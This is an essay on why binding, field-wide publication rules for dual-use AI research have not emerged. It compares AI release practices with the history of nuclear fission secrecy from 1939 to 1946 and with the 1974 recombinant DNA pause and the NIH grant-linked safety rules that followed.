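# Why binding field-wide AI publication norms have not emerged

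## What a binding publication rule is, and how AI research gets published

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) publish quickly and in unusual detail. Most of them work in machine learning, where a program learns a task from examples instead of following steps written by a programmer. They commonly share the paper, often the code, and sometimes the trained program. Much of this research is dual-use, meaning that the same result can be used for good or harm. For example, a system that writes fluent text can help someone write an office letter or a phishing email.

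Since the late 2010s, researchers, companies and non-profit groups have proposed ways to handle such results, from checklists to reviews before release, but none has become a rule for the whole field. Other sciences have faced similar problems, and some ended up with rules that carry penalties. People use the word "norm" for anything from a habit to a law, so explaining the difference requires a few definitions.

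### Norms, rules and penalties

A publication norm is a shared expectation about what research people make public, when, in what detail and to whom. The political scientists Crawford and Ostrom, in *A Grammar of Institutions*, sorted regularities in how people behave into rules, norms and shared strategies. In their scheme, a rule differs from a norm by having an "or else", a consequence for whoever breaks it. *The Grammar of Institutions* (2008) objects that almost any expectation comes with some "or else" if one looks for it. That seems right, since a researcher who ignores colleagues' expectations will usually be criticized for it. The distinction therefore has to depend on the kind of consequence. From here on, a rule is binding if someone else imposes a real penalty on whoever breaks it, such as a funder withdrawing a grant, a conference rejecting a paper or a court convicting someone.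 Angry posts on social media do not count. The enforcer is the body able to impose the penalty.

A norm can also cover one organisation or a whole field. A laboratory where people show a draft to a colleague before sending it off has a voluntary norm. A company whose lawyers must approve every paper has a binding one, since it can dismiss an employee who skips the step, but it has no hold over anyone who works elsewhere. The expectation that researchers post their code with the paper is common across machine learning but voluntary, and nobody pays a fine for ignoring it. The ban on plagiarism comes closest to being both binding and field-wide, which here means that it applies to university, company and independent researchers alike, across countries. No world authority enforces the ban. Journals retract the papers and universities discipline the authors, each acting separately, so a field-wide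 rule can work without a single enforcer if enough separate ones punish the same thing.

AI already has a voluntary field-wide norm, and it favours publishing. The law professor Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, wrote that early leaders of machine learning deliberately created it so that others could check advances and build on them. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, cite as evidence the backlash against *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a journal that restricted access to its papers. In the survey behind *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), however, machine-learning researchers who knew more about AI safety, or gave it higher priority, were more likely to support pre-publication review, a check of a result for possible harm before it becomes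 public. The survey measured opinions, and researchers who favour review may still publish without it.

### What a researcher can hold back

Suppose a team builds a program that imitates a person's voice. The team could withhold the idea itself, for instance that a cloned voice would be useful in a telephone scam. It could describe the idea but withhold the method, an account detailed enough for someone else to rebuild the program. It could withhold the source code, the recordings used as training data, or the model weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without asking anyone. Or the team could publish all of this but not put a working demonstration online.

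Different parts of a research release can help different wrongdoers. In *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) distinguish a product hazard, a finished tool that people with almost no skill can use, from a data hazard, such as code or weights that help people with some technical ability. They also describe an attention hazard, where publicity alerts people to a misuse they had not thought of. Precautions against one hazard can make another worse. For example, publicity about voice-cloning scams may push telephone companies to make caller numbers harder to fake, but it also tells scammers about voice cloning.

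There are several steps between full publication and silence. Solaiman (2023) ordered them in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* after looking at systems that developers announced from 2018 to 2022.

| Step | What outsiders get | Example, as first released |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | DeepMind's language model Gopher |
| Gradual or staged release | Versions in steps, with time between them to watch for misuse | OpenAI's language model GPT-2 |
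| Hosted access | Use of the model on the developer's servers, through a website or chat service | The image generator Midjourney |
| Cloud or API access | A connection through which their own software can send requests | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | All components, including training data | BLOOM, from the BigScience research community |

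A developer cannot count on staying at the release step it chose. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, began with hosted access and planned to release the weights later, but someone leaked them 12 days in. Solaiman also notes that a developer who sends weights only to approved researchers cannot see whether they pass the files on.

Researchers can also choose when to release their work. Ovadya and Whittlestone list release on a fixed date, after a periodic review of the risk, or after an outside event, such as another team publishing the same thing. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes four levels of disclosure. At one level, researchers share weights or test records with vetted people who try to replicate the study. At another, when they restrict something, they register that fact and the reason, then release the material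 once the risk has fallen.

Withholding is common in AI research. Whittlestone and Ovadya observe that few laboratories always publish enough for a straightforward replication. According to *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024), Meta released the weights of LLaMA-2 but kept back the code and the reward model (the component that scores answers) from the training stage that used human feedback. The motive for withholding is usually hard to establish. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early report on criminal and political misuse, found that those who withheld AI results at the time mostly did so to protect intellectual property. Solaiman lists both competition and misuse as reasons for keeping back training code. Crootof calls the risk that a developer will cite danger to cover self-interest the "pretext problem". She proposes that developers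 say openly what a system can do and why they are withholding parts of it, so that others can judge their reasons. A poor excuse might embarrass a company, but the company would not lose a grant or a licence over it.

### The route from result to publication

A machine-learning result can become public in four main ways, and most important results use more than one. The quickest is a preprint, a paper shared before, or sometimes instead of, journal or conference publication. Most AI preprints go to arXiv, a free online archive whose moderators check that a submission is on topic and scholarly in form but do not send it to referees. Researchers may also submit the paper to a conference, where two or more other researchers judge whether it is sound, new and significant. Conference acceptance still matters a great deal for careers. A third way is to release code and model weights in public repositories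 such as GitHub and Hugging Face. Finally, *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) notes that companies often announce a model with a self-published technical paper and, more recently, with a model card, a short document describing the model. *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), from the non-profit Partnership on AI, counted all of these as publication and warned that AI often has no clear line between sharing research and launching a product.

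Someone can refuse a paper at almost every step of this route, but nobody has the power to keep it from the public. A conference can reject a paper that has been on arXiv for months. If arXiv removed it, the authors could put the file on their own website. An employer can forbid only its own staff to publish. A government can threaten prison, but its power mostly stops at the border. Solaiman found no standards body for release decisions, nor even a default convener for discussing them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes staged release, structured access and release gradients as decisions a developer makes about its own interface.

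The people who publish this way are also a mixed group. DeepMind is based in London, OpenAI in San Francisco and DeepSeek in Hangzhou. University researchers often hold a second post at a technology company. EleutherAI, a decentralised collective, released its language model GPT-J with all its components, and more than 1,000 researchers took part in BigScience. A rule that covered only universities, or only American companies, would miss a good part of the field.

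*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) sketches a system in which high-risk organisations and researchers would have to submit results to a verification authority before publication. Officials, perhaps using automated classifiers to speed up the process, would check whether the work fell into a restricted category. This would require a list of restricted categories and at least one government willing to compel people to submit.

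### Five explanations

One possible reason AI has no such checkpoint, or any other field-wide rule with a penalty, is that nobody licenses AI researchers. Doctors and lawyers need a licence that a board can take away, but machine-learning researchers don't need one. Whittlestone and Ovadya make a broader version of the point, that biology and computer security have specialist organisations to support their procedures, such as sorting microorganisms by risk. If the lack of a licensing board explains the lack of binding rules, such rules should appear where someone controls entry to the work. The explanation would be weaker if a funder or a group of journals enforced binding rules in a field without licensing, or if a licensing scheme made no difference to what people published.

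Rivalry between countries and between firms could also explain the lack of binding norms. Joint restraint is a collective action problem. Everyone would gain from it, but each has a reason to break it, because those who ignore an agreement not to publish gain an edge over those who keep it. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the "defector problem". Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) blamed the shortage of norms on fragmentation in how people research, develop and fund AI, and called for a standard approach across many jurisdictions. It is less clear how rivals would agree on one. If rivalry is the cause, rules should form most easily where few actors hold the capability, preferably under one government. Restraint that survived open competition would be evidence against this explanation.

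Publishing first brings jobs, tenure, grants and prestige, and Partnership on AI reported that researchers fear being overtaken by a rival while a review holds up their paper. Competition for credit explains the lack of binding rules better at universities than at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, because a secret method may be worth more to those companies than citations. If credit is the obstacle, researchers would be expected to accept a delay when they can still prove they were first. Cases of scientists giving up priority and getting nothing in return would be evidence against this explanation.

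A fourth possibility is that machine learning is too general for anyone to say which results are dangerous. Partnership on AI gives the example of a new version of gradient descent, the procedure by which a model adjusts its numbers during training, which would have too many possible consequences to list. Ovadya and Whittlestone add three difficulties. Two harmless papers may combine into something harmful. Progress can come in such small steps that no single paper crosses a line. A whole subfield's goal may also be hazardous, as with convincing dialogue, which can comfort people or manipulate them. Journals that wrote ethical guidelines for stem cell research could follow an international society of stem cell scientists, but AI has no agreed account of its risks. If so, rules should form where someone can specify the hazard, as a list of organisms or a type of weapon design. A firm rule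 about a vague hazard would count against this explanation.

Finally, AI may have lacked a triggering event, an accident or attack that everyone could blame on a published result. The United States set up its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises on dual-use biology, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed. Partnership on AI hoped that AI would not have to wait for a similar event. If such an event is necessary, rules will usually come only after disasters.

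The lack of a binding rule may not be a failure, though people who offer these explanations tend to assume it is. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) argues that a publication can help both people who want to misuse a technology and people trying to stop them, and that a disclosure norm suited to one field may not suit AI. If defenders gain more than attackers from open papers, AI researchers have a good reason not to copy biologists' disclosure norms.

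### How focusing events lead to policy

Political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis, disaster or powerful symbol that draws official attention to a problem. He described three streams that run through government more or less independently: problems, proposed solutions, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. A policy window opens when the streams meet, often only for a short time. A disaster can supply the problem, but someone must already have a workable proposal, and politicians must want it.

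DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, found Kingdon's definition of a focusing event imprecise and used Thomas Birkland's stricter one. Birkland defines a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests future harm, concentrates that harm on a place or a community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public almost simultaneously. He calls it "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much an event will matter. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents he studied changed which issues dominated discussion.

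An event that draws attention does not always lead to a new law. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings in the United States draw enormous attention but seldom change policy, because opposing groups quickly offer rival accounts of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research suggesting that a single event rarely creates an opportunity for policy change and that experience of several events does more. Signé (2026) reviews this literature in *From agenda setting to policy adoption* and adds that it matters whether the causes are clear and whether organised groups are ready to act.

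AI research fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event awkwardly. Harm from a published method may be slow and spread thinly over many people, as with a gradual loss of trust in recordings. Solaiman notes that investigators may struggle to trace an effect to a particular system. So a great deal of harm could build up without producing a focusing event, and even a sudden disaster might be hard to trace to a paper.

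### Questions for each case

Five questions make cases as different as nuclear physics and conference reviewing comparable.

1. Who could punish a breach? The answer may be a state, a funder, a journal, an employer, a licensing board or nobody.
2. How many actors had to comply? A dozen laboratories in one country can settle things in a way that thousands of researchers in fifty countries cannot.
3. How well could anyone define the hazard? An enforcer needs to know, before publication, which results fall under the rule.
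4. What triggered action? It could be a disaster, a war, a scandal, or scientists who grew worried before anything had happened.
5. What did the rule cover? Some rules govern how people do the work and leave publication alone. Among those that do touch publication, a rule that removes one technical detail costs an author far less credit than one that suppresses the paper.

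## Nuclear fission: from voluntary silence to secrecy by law, 1939–1946

Early in 1939 a handful of physicists asked colleagues in four countries to stop publishing results on one narrow subject, but the attempt collapsed within weeks. In the summer of 1940 American physicists agreed to nearly the same thing. Several people took part in both attempts, which makes it easier to see what had changed. In 1946 Congress passed a law that required secrecy about nuclear weapons and allowed the death penalty for the worst breaches.

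In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Germany found that a neutron, an uncharged particle from an atom's nucleus, could split a uranium nucleus. This process, called nuclear fission, releases energy. If each split also released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split more atoms and sustain a chain reaction. The number of neutrons from each split therefore mattered for both power stations and bombs, and at the start of 1939 nobody had measured it.

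### Szilard's appeal and the French refusal

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left continental Europe to escape the Nazis, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reconstructed what Szilard did next from letters and interviews. In 1935 Szilard suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that physicists share dangerous results only among laboratories in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. British physicists thought his reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. He had also patented his ideas, and some suspected that he wanted money.

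By January 1939 Szilard was in New York without a job, and took his worry to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it.

Szilard then wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French group in Paris. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled telling Joliot that nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. The letter, dated 2 February 1939, is much vaguer. In it, Szilard mentioned bombs that would be dangerous "in the hands of certain governments", but he wrote that the New York physicists had reached no conclusion and that he would cable if they did. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission experiments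 and did not mention secrecy. The French heard nothing more for weeks and assumed Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they reported in the journal *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

Fermi, Szilard and their colleagues had found the same thing. On 16 March, the day after German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, they sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then persuaded Fermi to ask the journal to hold them. Fermi disliked the idea but went along with the majority. When the French note appeared, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission. He also argued that Joliot would have to stop publishing too, because otherwise the Americans could read French results while the French could not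 read theirs.

On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a definite plan. Authors would send papers to journals as usual to establish the date of each discovery, but the journals would delay printing. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists backed the plan and expected *Nature* to cooperate. A rival group in Washington promised to hold back future papers, and so did Niels Bohr of Copenhagen, who doubted that a bomb was possible.

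Joliot's group replied around 5 April that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, since an American news service had already reported neutron results from Washington. Szilard explained that those neutrons were a different, harmless kind, released seconds after the nucleus split. Joliot cabled back that he would publish. George Pegram, the senior Columbia physicist whom Fermi and Szilard had asked to decide, concluded that secrecy was hopeless, and the Columbia papers went to print.

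The French had several reasons, most of which the participants gave Weart decades later. Joliot believed in an international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy for secrecy. He and his colleagues feared that if they waited, others would overtake them and they would struggle to raise money for nuclear power, which they thought much closer than a bomb. They also doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were promoting it, and Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr would have carried more weight. They also did not believe that manuscripts passed around four countries would stay out of Germany.

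In a letter to Szilard of 19 April 1939, Joliot accepted the principle of an agreement but thought it would work only if it covered every laboratory able to do the research. He added that he had already read about the energy from fission in journals and newspapers. He did not mention credit or funding, but he might have left out such motives in a polite letter to a competitor. An author who holds back a paper loses little if everyone else does the same, so the fear of losing priority depended largely on doubt that other laboratories would hold back too.

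On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real prospect. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and three physicists in Germany wrote to the education ministry and the War Office. Weart concludes that the French paper set off officially supported research in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

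### The censorship committee of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Lew Kowarski, one of Joliot's collaborators, called the earlier exchange of papers with Fermi "collaboration by publication" in an interview used in the Nuclear Museum's *World War II*. Physicists in the United States, which was still neutral, continued to publish.

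Szilard kept trying to limit publication. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a paper with detailed calculations for a nuclear reactor and asked the editor not to print it, a unilateral restraint like the one OpenAI attempted with GPT-2 in 2019. He also persuaded a graduate student to hold back a doctoral thesis. He suggested to the government's uranium committee that a special fund supplement the salaries of young physicists without a reputation, to compensate them for giving up publications. The committee did not act on this, and at its April meeting an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

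One result withheld that spring may have mattered a great deal. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few, which made it a good choice. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement, and Fermi lost his temper, but this time Pegram sided with Szilard and Fermi did not publish. Later in 1940 German scientists measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too much, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen they never obtained enough of. Weart writes only that publication "might conceivably" have changed the war.

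In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that uranium in a reactor would turn into a new element, later named plutonium, that could itself undergo fission. Without realising it, he had described the easiest route to an atomic bomb. Turner agreed to delay the paper, but on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had observed the first step of the process but had not connected it with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested that the letter revealed too much.

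Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, already had a plan for a committee to control publication. He proposed it soon after joining a division of the National Research Council, the part of the National Academy of Sciences that organises advice from scientists. Weart dates the proposal to about the beginning of June, but *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official account of the bomb project by the physicist Henry Smyth, puts it at a meeting in April. If Smyth is right, the Berkeley letter did not prompt the committee, though the protests helped win support for it.

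The committee covered all research of possible military interest, and Breit chaired its uranium subcommittee. When an editor was unsure about a paper, he sent a copy to Breit directly or through the main committee's chairman. Breit usually mailed it to the other members, collected their opinions and told the editor whether to print it. A limited number of researchers could read the sensitive papers, which Breit expected to publish eventually with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

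The plan surprised some editors and senior physicists, but they agreed to it. As German troops chased the remains of the French army, Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis."

### What the silence achieved and what it gave away

Within a few weeks the committee controlled publication of fission research across the United States, though no government official had ordered anyone to comply. Smyth called the arrangement very successful and purely voluntary. His praise deserves some caution because he had worked on the bomb project and was writing an official history, but the National Academy of Sciences memoir *Gregory Breit* (2024) also mentions many important papers that authors withheld until after the war. As physicists moved into war work, they wrote fewer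 papers for the committee to judge, and by Smyth's account submissions almost stopped.

The committee could not take back what was already in print. In *About Necessity to Organize Activities in the Use of Atomic Energy* (February 1941), the Soviet researcher V. A. Maslov urged the Soviet defence commissar to act. Maslov cited numerous recent papers, most of them foreign, as evidence that a chain reaction was possible.

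The gap in the journals was also informative. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the army, got hold of recent foreign journals in 1942 and noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had vanished. According to Scientific Russia's short profile *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin recommending that the Soviet Union build one. He may have had a personal reason to notice, since he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes Igor Golovin, a biographer of the Soviet project's scientific director Igor Kurchatov, as recalling that the lack of any American response to this discovery helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were working on a bomb.

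Flerov's letter was probably not the only reason Stalin started a small programme in 1942–43. The archive description of a later letter from Kurchatov to the secret police chief attributes the programme to pressure from Soviet scientists and to intelligence reports about the Anglo-American project. The silence was also public. TIME reported that the National Academy and the Research Council had announced "voluntary censorship" of scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one. Censorship could hide a measurement such as the carbon value much better than it could hide the project's existence.

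### Restricted data

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created the Atomic Energy Commission and gave it control of a new category of information called "restricted data". The category covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains a chain reaction), and using that material for power. Such data was secret unless the Commission judged it safe to publish and released it.

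Lawyers call restricted data "born secret". Information ordinarily becomes secret when an official classifies it, but a calculation that falls within the definition of restricted data is restricted from the moment someone makes it, even if that person has never worked for the government. It stays restricted until an official releases it.

Anyone who disclosed restricted data with reason to believe it would be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation faced up to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine. If the person intended either result, the maximum rose to twenty years and $20,000. A person who intended to injure the United States could be sentenced to death or life imprisonment if the jury recommended it.

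Congress also gave the Commission ownership of all fissionable material in the country and of every plant able to make enough for a bomb, so a physicist who wanted to work on atomic weapons had one possible employer, which also decided what was secret. The Commission's contractors had to agree not to give anyone access to restricted data until the FBI had investigated that person. Inventors could no longer patent anything useful only for atomic weapons, though they could apply for an award. Because the Commission controlled both bomb-making material and information about bombs, it is hard to separate the effect of secrecy on the spread of weapons from the effect of controlling uranium and plutonium.

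### The *Progressive* case

The obvious test of "born secret" came in 1979, when someone outside this system worked out a secret independently. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The managing editor sent a copy to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. Officials replied that much of it was restricted data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, and the government went to court under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which had replaced the 1946 law and kept its central idea.

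The government claimed that it could censor even information from public sources if combining it created a grave enough danger. The magazine answered that anyone diligent could find the same material and that other countries already had it or could get it. In affidavits reprinted in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, its experts said the basic "secret" came down to eleven lines of the manuscript, which competent scientists could derive from open literature and ordinary physics.

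In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction ordering the magazine not to publish the article before a trial. American courts are extremely reluctant to block publication in advance, and Warren knew of no earlier case like it. He did not think the article would let anyone build a bomb in a basement, since building one takes large industry and skilled scientists, but he thought it might save a medium-sized country time. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would do repairable damage to press freedom, while wrongly allowing publication might contribute to nuclear war. He also found that some of the article's key concepts were not public, so he did not have to decide the hardest question, whether the state can suppress a compilation made entirely of public facts.

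The ban lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. *United States v. Progressive Inc*, in MTSU's First Amendment Encyclopedia, records that other newspapers published the information, the government dropped its case, and the magazine ran the article in November 1979. No appeals court ruled on whether information can be born secret, and communicating restricted data remains an offence under the U.S. Code (*Communication of Restricted Data*). The case suggests that the law could temporarily stop a named publisher but could not contain a secret that several people outside the government had already worked out.

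### What made silence possible

The small number of laboratories made voluntary silence easier to coordinate, but the attempt still failed. In early 1939 only the Paris and Columbia groups were carrying out the crucial neutron experiment, and almost every important American physics paper passed through one editor's office. Most of the key people had agreed to wait, but one group's refusal was enough to end the effort because that group could publish the same result.

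Physicists could also name the dangerous quantities, such as neutrons per fission or neutron absorption in carbon, which made the committee's work manageable. But not all of them saw the danger, and someone still had to calculate it before a paper came out. Fermi and Bohr doubted in 1939 that anyone could build a bomb, and a year later McMillan and Abelson published a step towards plutonium without noticing its significance.

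The war seems to have been the main reason the silence began. Protection for authors' priority cannot explain the change, since the 1939 plan had offered it too. Lawrence said the war had changed his mind. It had also reduced competition, because by June 1940 British, French and German physicists had stopped publishing on fission. An American who held back a paper was then much less likely to see a rival publish the result first. Breit's official position probably helped as well, though it is impossible to say how far he would have got in peacetime.

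Government employment cannot explain why the censorship began, because the new national defence research committee awarded its first contract, $40,000 to Columbia, months later, in November 1940. But government work, and then the 1946 Act, kept the secrecy going after the war. By spring 1946 the editor of the *Physical Review* was already discussing with other leading physicists when to print the withheld studies, according to letters described by APS News (2024), and the journal published them that year. Without the Act, little would have stopped American physicists from publishing the rest.

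## Gene splicing: the 1974 pause and the safety rules tied to research grants

In July 1974 eleven biologists in the United States asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments until someone had worked out how dangerous they were. Unlike Szilard, they did not ask anyone to keep results secret. Two years later the main American funder of medical research issued detailed safety rules, and researchers who broke them could lose grants. The case shows how scientists came to accept binding rules on laboratory work, but much less about whether they would accept rules on what they publish.

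Researchers make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. They usually put the result into a bacterium, which copies the new DNA every time it divides.

### The experiment Berg gave up

In 1970 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that carries tumour genes, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a US bioethics commission, Cook-Deegan (1997) recounts that Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course in 1971. Robert Pollack, one of the instructors, phoned Berg to talk him out of it. Pollack feared that bacteria carrying tumour genes might infect laboratory workers, because biologists mostly used *E. coli* for such work and it also lives in the human gut.

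Cook-Deegan writes that Berg meant to put the DNA into bacteria, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* denies this. Either way, Berg stopped because he could not be certain his staff were safe.

By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, and the bacteria copied and used it. Scientists at a conference that June voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the Academy turned to Berg. Meanwhile other researchers were asking for plasmids, the small loops of DNA that carry new genes into bacteria. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some of them wanted to do the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up, and he recalled being "really shocked."

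Berg's committee met in April 1974 and published its letter in July, in *Science*, *Nature* and the Academy's own journal. In it, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists to defer two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes that their strain did not already carry, or new combinations of resistance that did not exist in nature
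- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria.

They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, to set up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that they had very little data and that their worry rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Cohen and Boyer, who were among the people best able to do the experiments, both signed and so promised not to do them.

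*Time* compared the letter to the physicists' 1939 appeal, but Berg's committee listed the papers describing the new technique in the letter's notes, so anyone could look them up.

### From Asilomar to the NIH Guidelines

In February 1975 about 150 people from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause. They agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should go ahead with precautions matched to the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of physical containment, from wearing laboratory coats and not eating or smoking at the bench to working behind airlocks and showering on the way out. The participants also proposed biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

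Scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference thought researchers should still not do a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copying toxin genes, or growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

NIH's new committee adopted the draft statement as interim rules almost immediately after the conference. After sixteen months of meetings and public comment, NIH director Donald Fredrickson released the final Guidelines on 23 June 1976. NIH (1976) described them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. They assigned each kind of experiment a physical containment level, from P1 to P4, and a biological one, from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that on average only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

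The Guidelines left authors free to publish whatever they found. Fredrickson planned to ask journal editors to have authors describe the containment they had used, which would have added detail to published papers.

### How NIH enforced the rules

The Guidelines bound NIH's own laboratories and everyone who received an NIH grant or contract. They were not law, but a funding agency could enforce them on the people it paid, as Johnson (1982) explains in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress. Other federal agencies soon agreed to require compliance too.

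Each university had an institutional biosafety committee to oversee the work. After a revision in 1978, at least two members of each committee had to come from outside the institution and represent the surrounding community. The committee reviewed some experiments in advance, and NIH also had to approve the riskier ones.

Three cases from Cook-Deegan's history show how enforcement worked. In early 1977 two young researchers at UCSF copied the rat genes for insulin and growth hormone with a plasmid that the NIH committee had approved but the director had not yet certified. Cook-Deegan thinks the breach was accidental at first. One of the two, Axel Ullrich, destroyed his bacteria and repeated the insulin work with a certified plasmid that was less safe. After *Science* reported the story in September, UCSF and NIH investigated and took no further action.

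Charles Thomas of Harvard, who openly called the dangers imaginary, lost the use of his NIH grants for recombinant DNA work for five months because an agreement was missing from NIH's files. Investigators then found that he had followed the rules.

Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was penalized much more heavily. In July 1980 he put recombinant DNA into two patients with thalassemia, an inherited blood disease, in Israel and Italy. He did not have permission from UCLA or NIH, and he had not told the Israeli authorities that he would use recombinant DNA. He resigned as head of his department, and several of his grants ended early. The Departmental Appeals Board's *UCLA School of Medicine* (1982), the ruling on his appeal, upheld NIH's decision to withhold $162,283.

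That grant was for research on mouse cells, and Cline's application had proposed no recombinant DNA work. NIH could therefore punish him for an experiment he did abroad by cutting off money for different research. It could not have done this to a foreign colleague who did the same experiment with foreign money. Cline's more serious offence was breaking the rules on experiments with human subjects, so the penalty might have been lighter if he had broken only the recombinant DNA rules.

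### Companies, cities and the relaxation of the rules

The obvious gap in the rules was research the government did not fund. Talbot (1983), in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, counted 16 bills on recombinant DNA in Congress in 1977 alone. Some would have required licences for researchers and laboratories. None of the 16 reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

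NIH instead invited companies to comply voluntarily. Fifty-one had registered their biosafety committees by 1983, and several had asked NIH for permission to grow large batches of bacteria that made products such as human insulin. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* claims that federal agencies compelled private laboratories to follow the Guidelines. But in accounts from the time, Talbot, who worked at NIH, and Johnson both describe the companies' compliance as voluntary.

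Some cities went further. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted P3 and P4 experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a board of residents studied the matter. Its members, who included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor with a heating-oil business, knew nothing about recombinant DNA at first. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the experiments under the NIH rules with a few additions, and the council agreed.

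By then scientists were becoming less worried. In June 1977 experts at a workshop agreed that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not make it dangerous. NIH lowered many containment requirements in December 1978. In July 1981 it exempted experiments with K-12, which biologists used in about 80% of recombinant DNA studies.

David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed with a colleague in 1981 that NIH drop all penalties and turn the Guidelines into a voluntary code. The committee rejected the idea and in February 1982 voted 17 to 3 for simpler rules that remained compulsory for institutions with NIH funding. After tying the rules to grants, NIH loosened them repeatedly but kept its power to punish violations.

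### Why scientists complied

The voluntary pause lasted about seven months, and Cook-Deegan knows of no one who broke it. The National Library of Medicine calls it "universally observed", but nobody was inspecting laboratories in 1974, so a breach could have gone unnoticed.

Few laboratories could do these experiments at the time, and members of Berg's committee ran several of the leading ones. The technique was also easy to define, so a biologist could tell before starting whether an experiment would join DNA from an animal virus to a bacterial plasmid.

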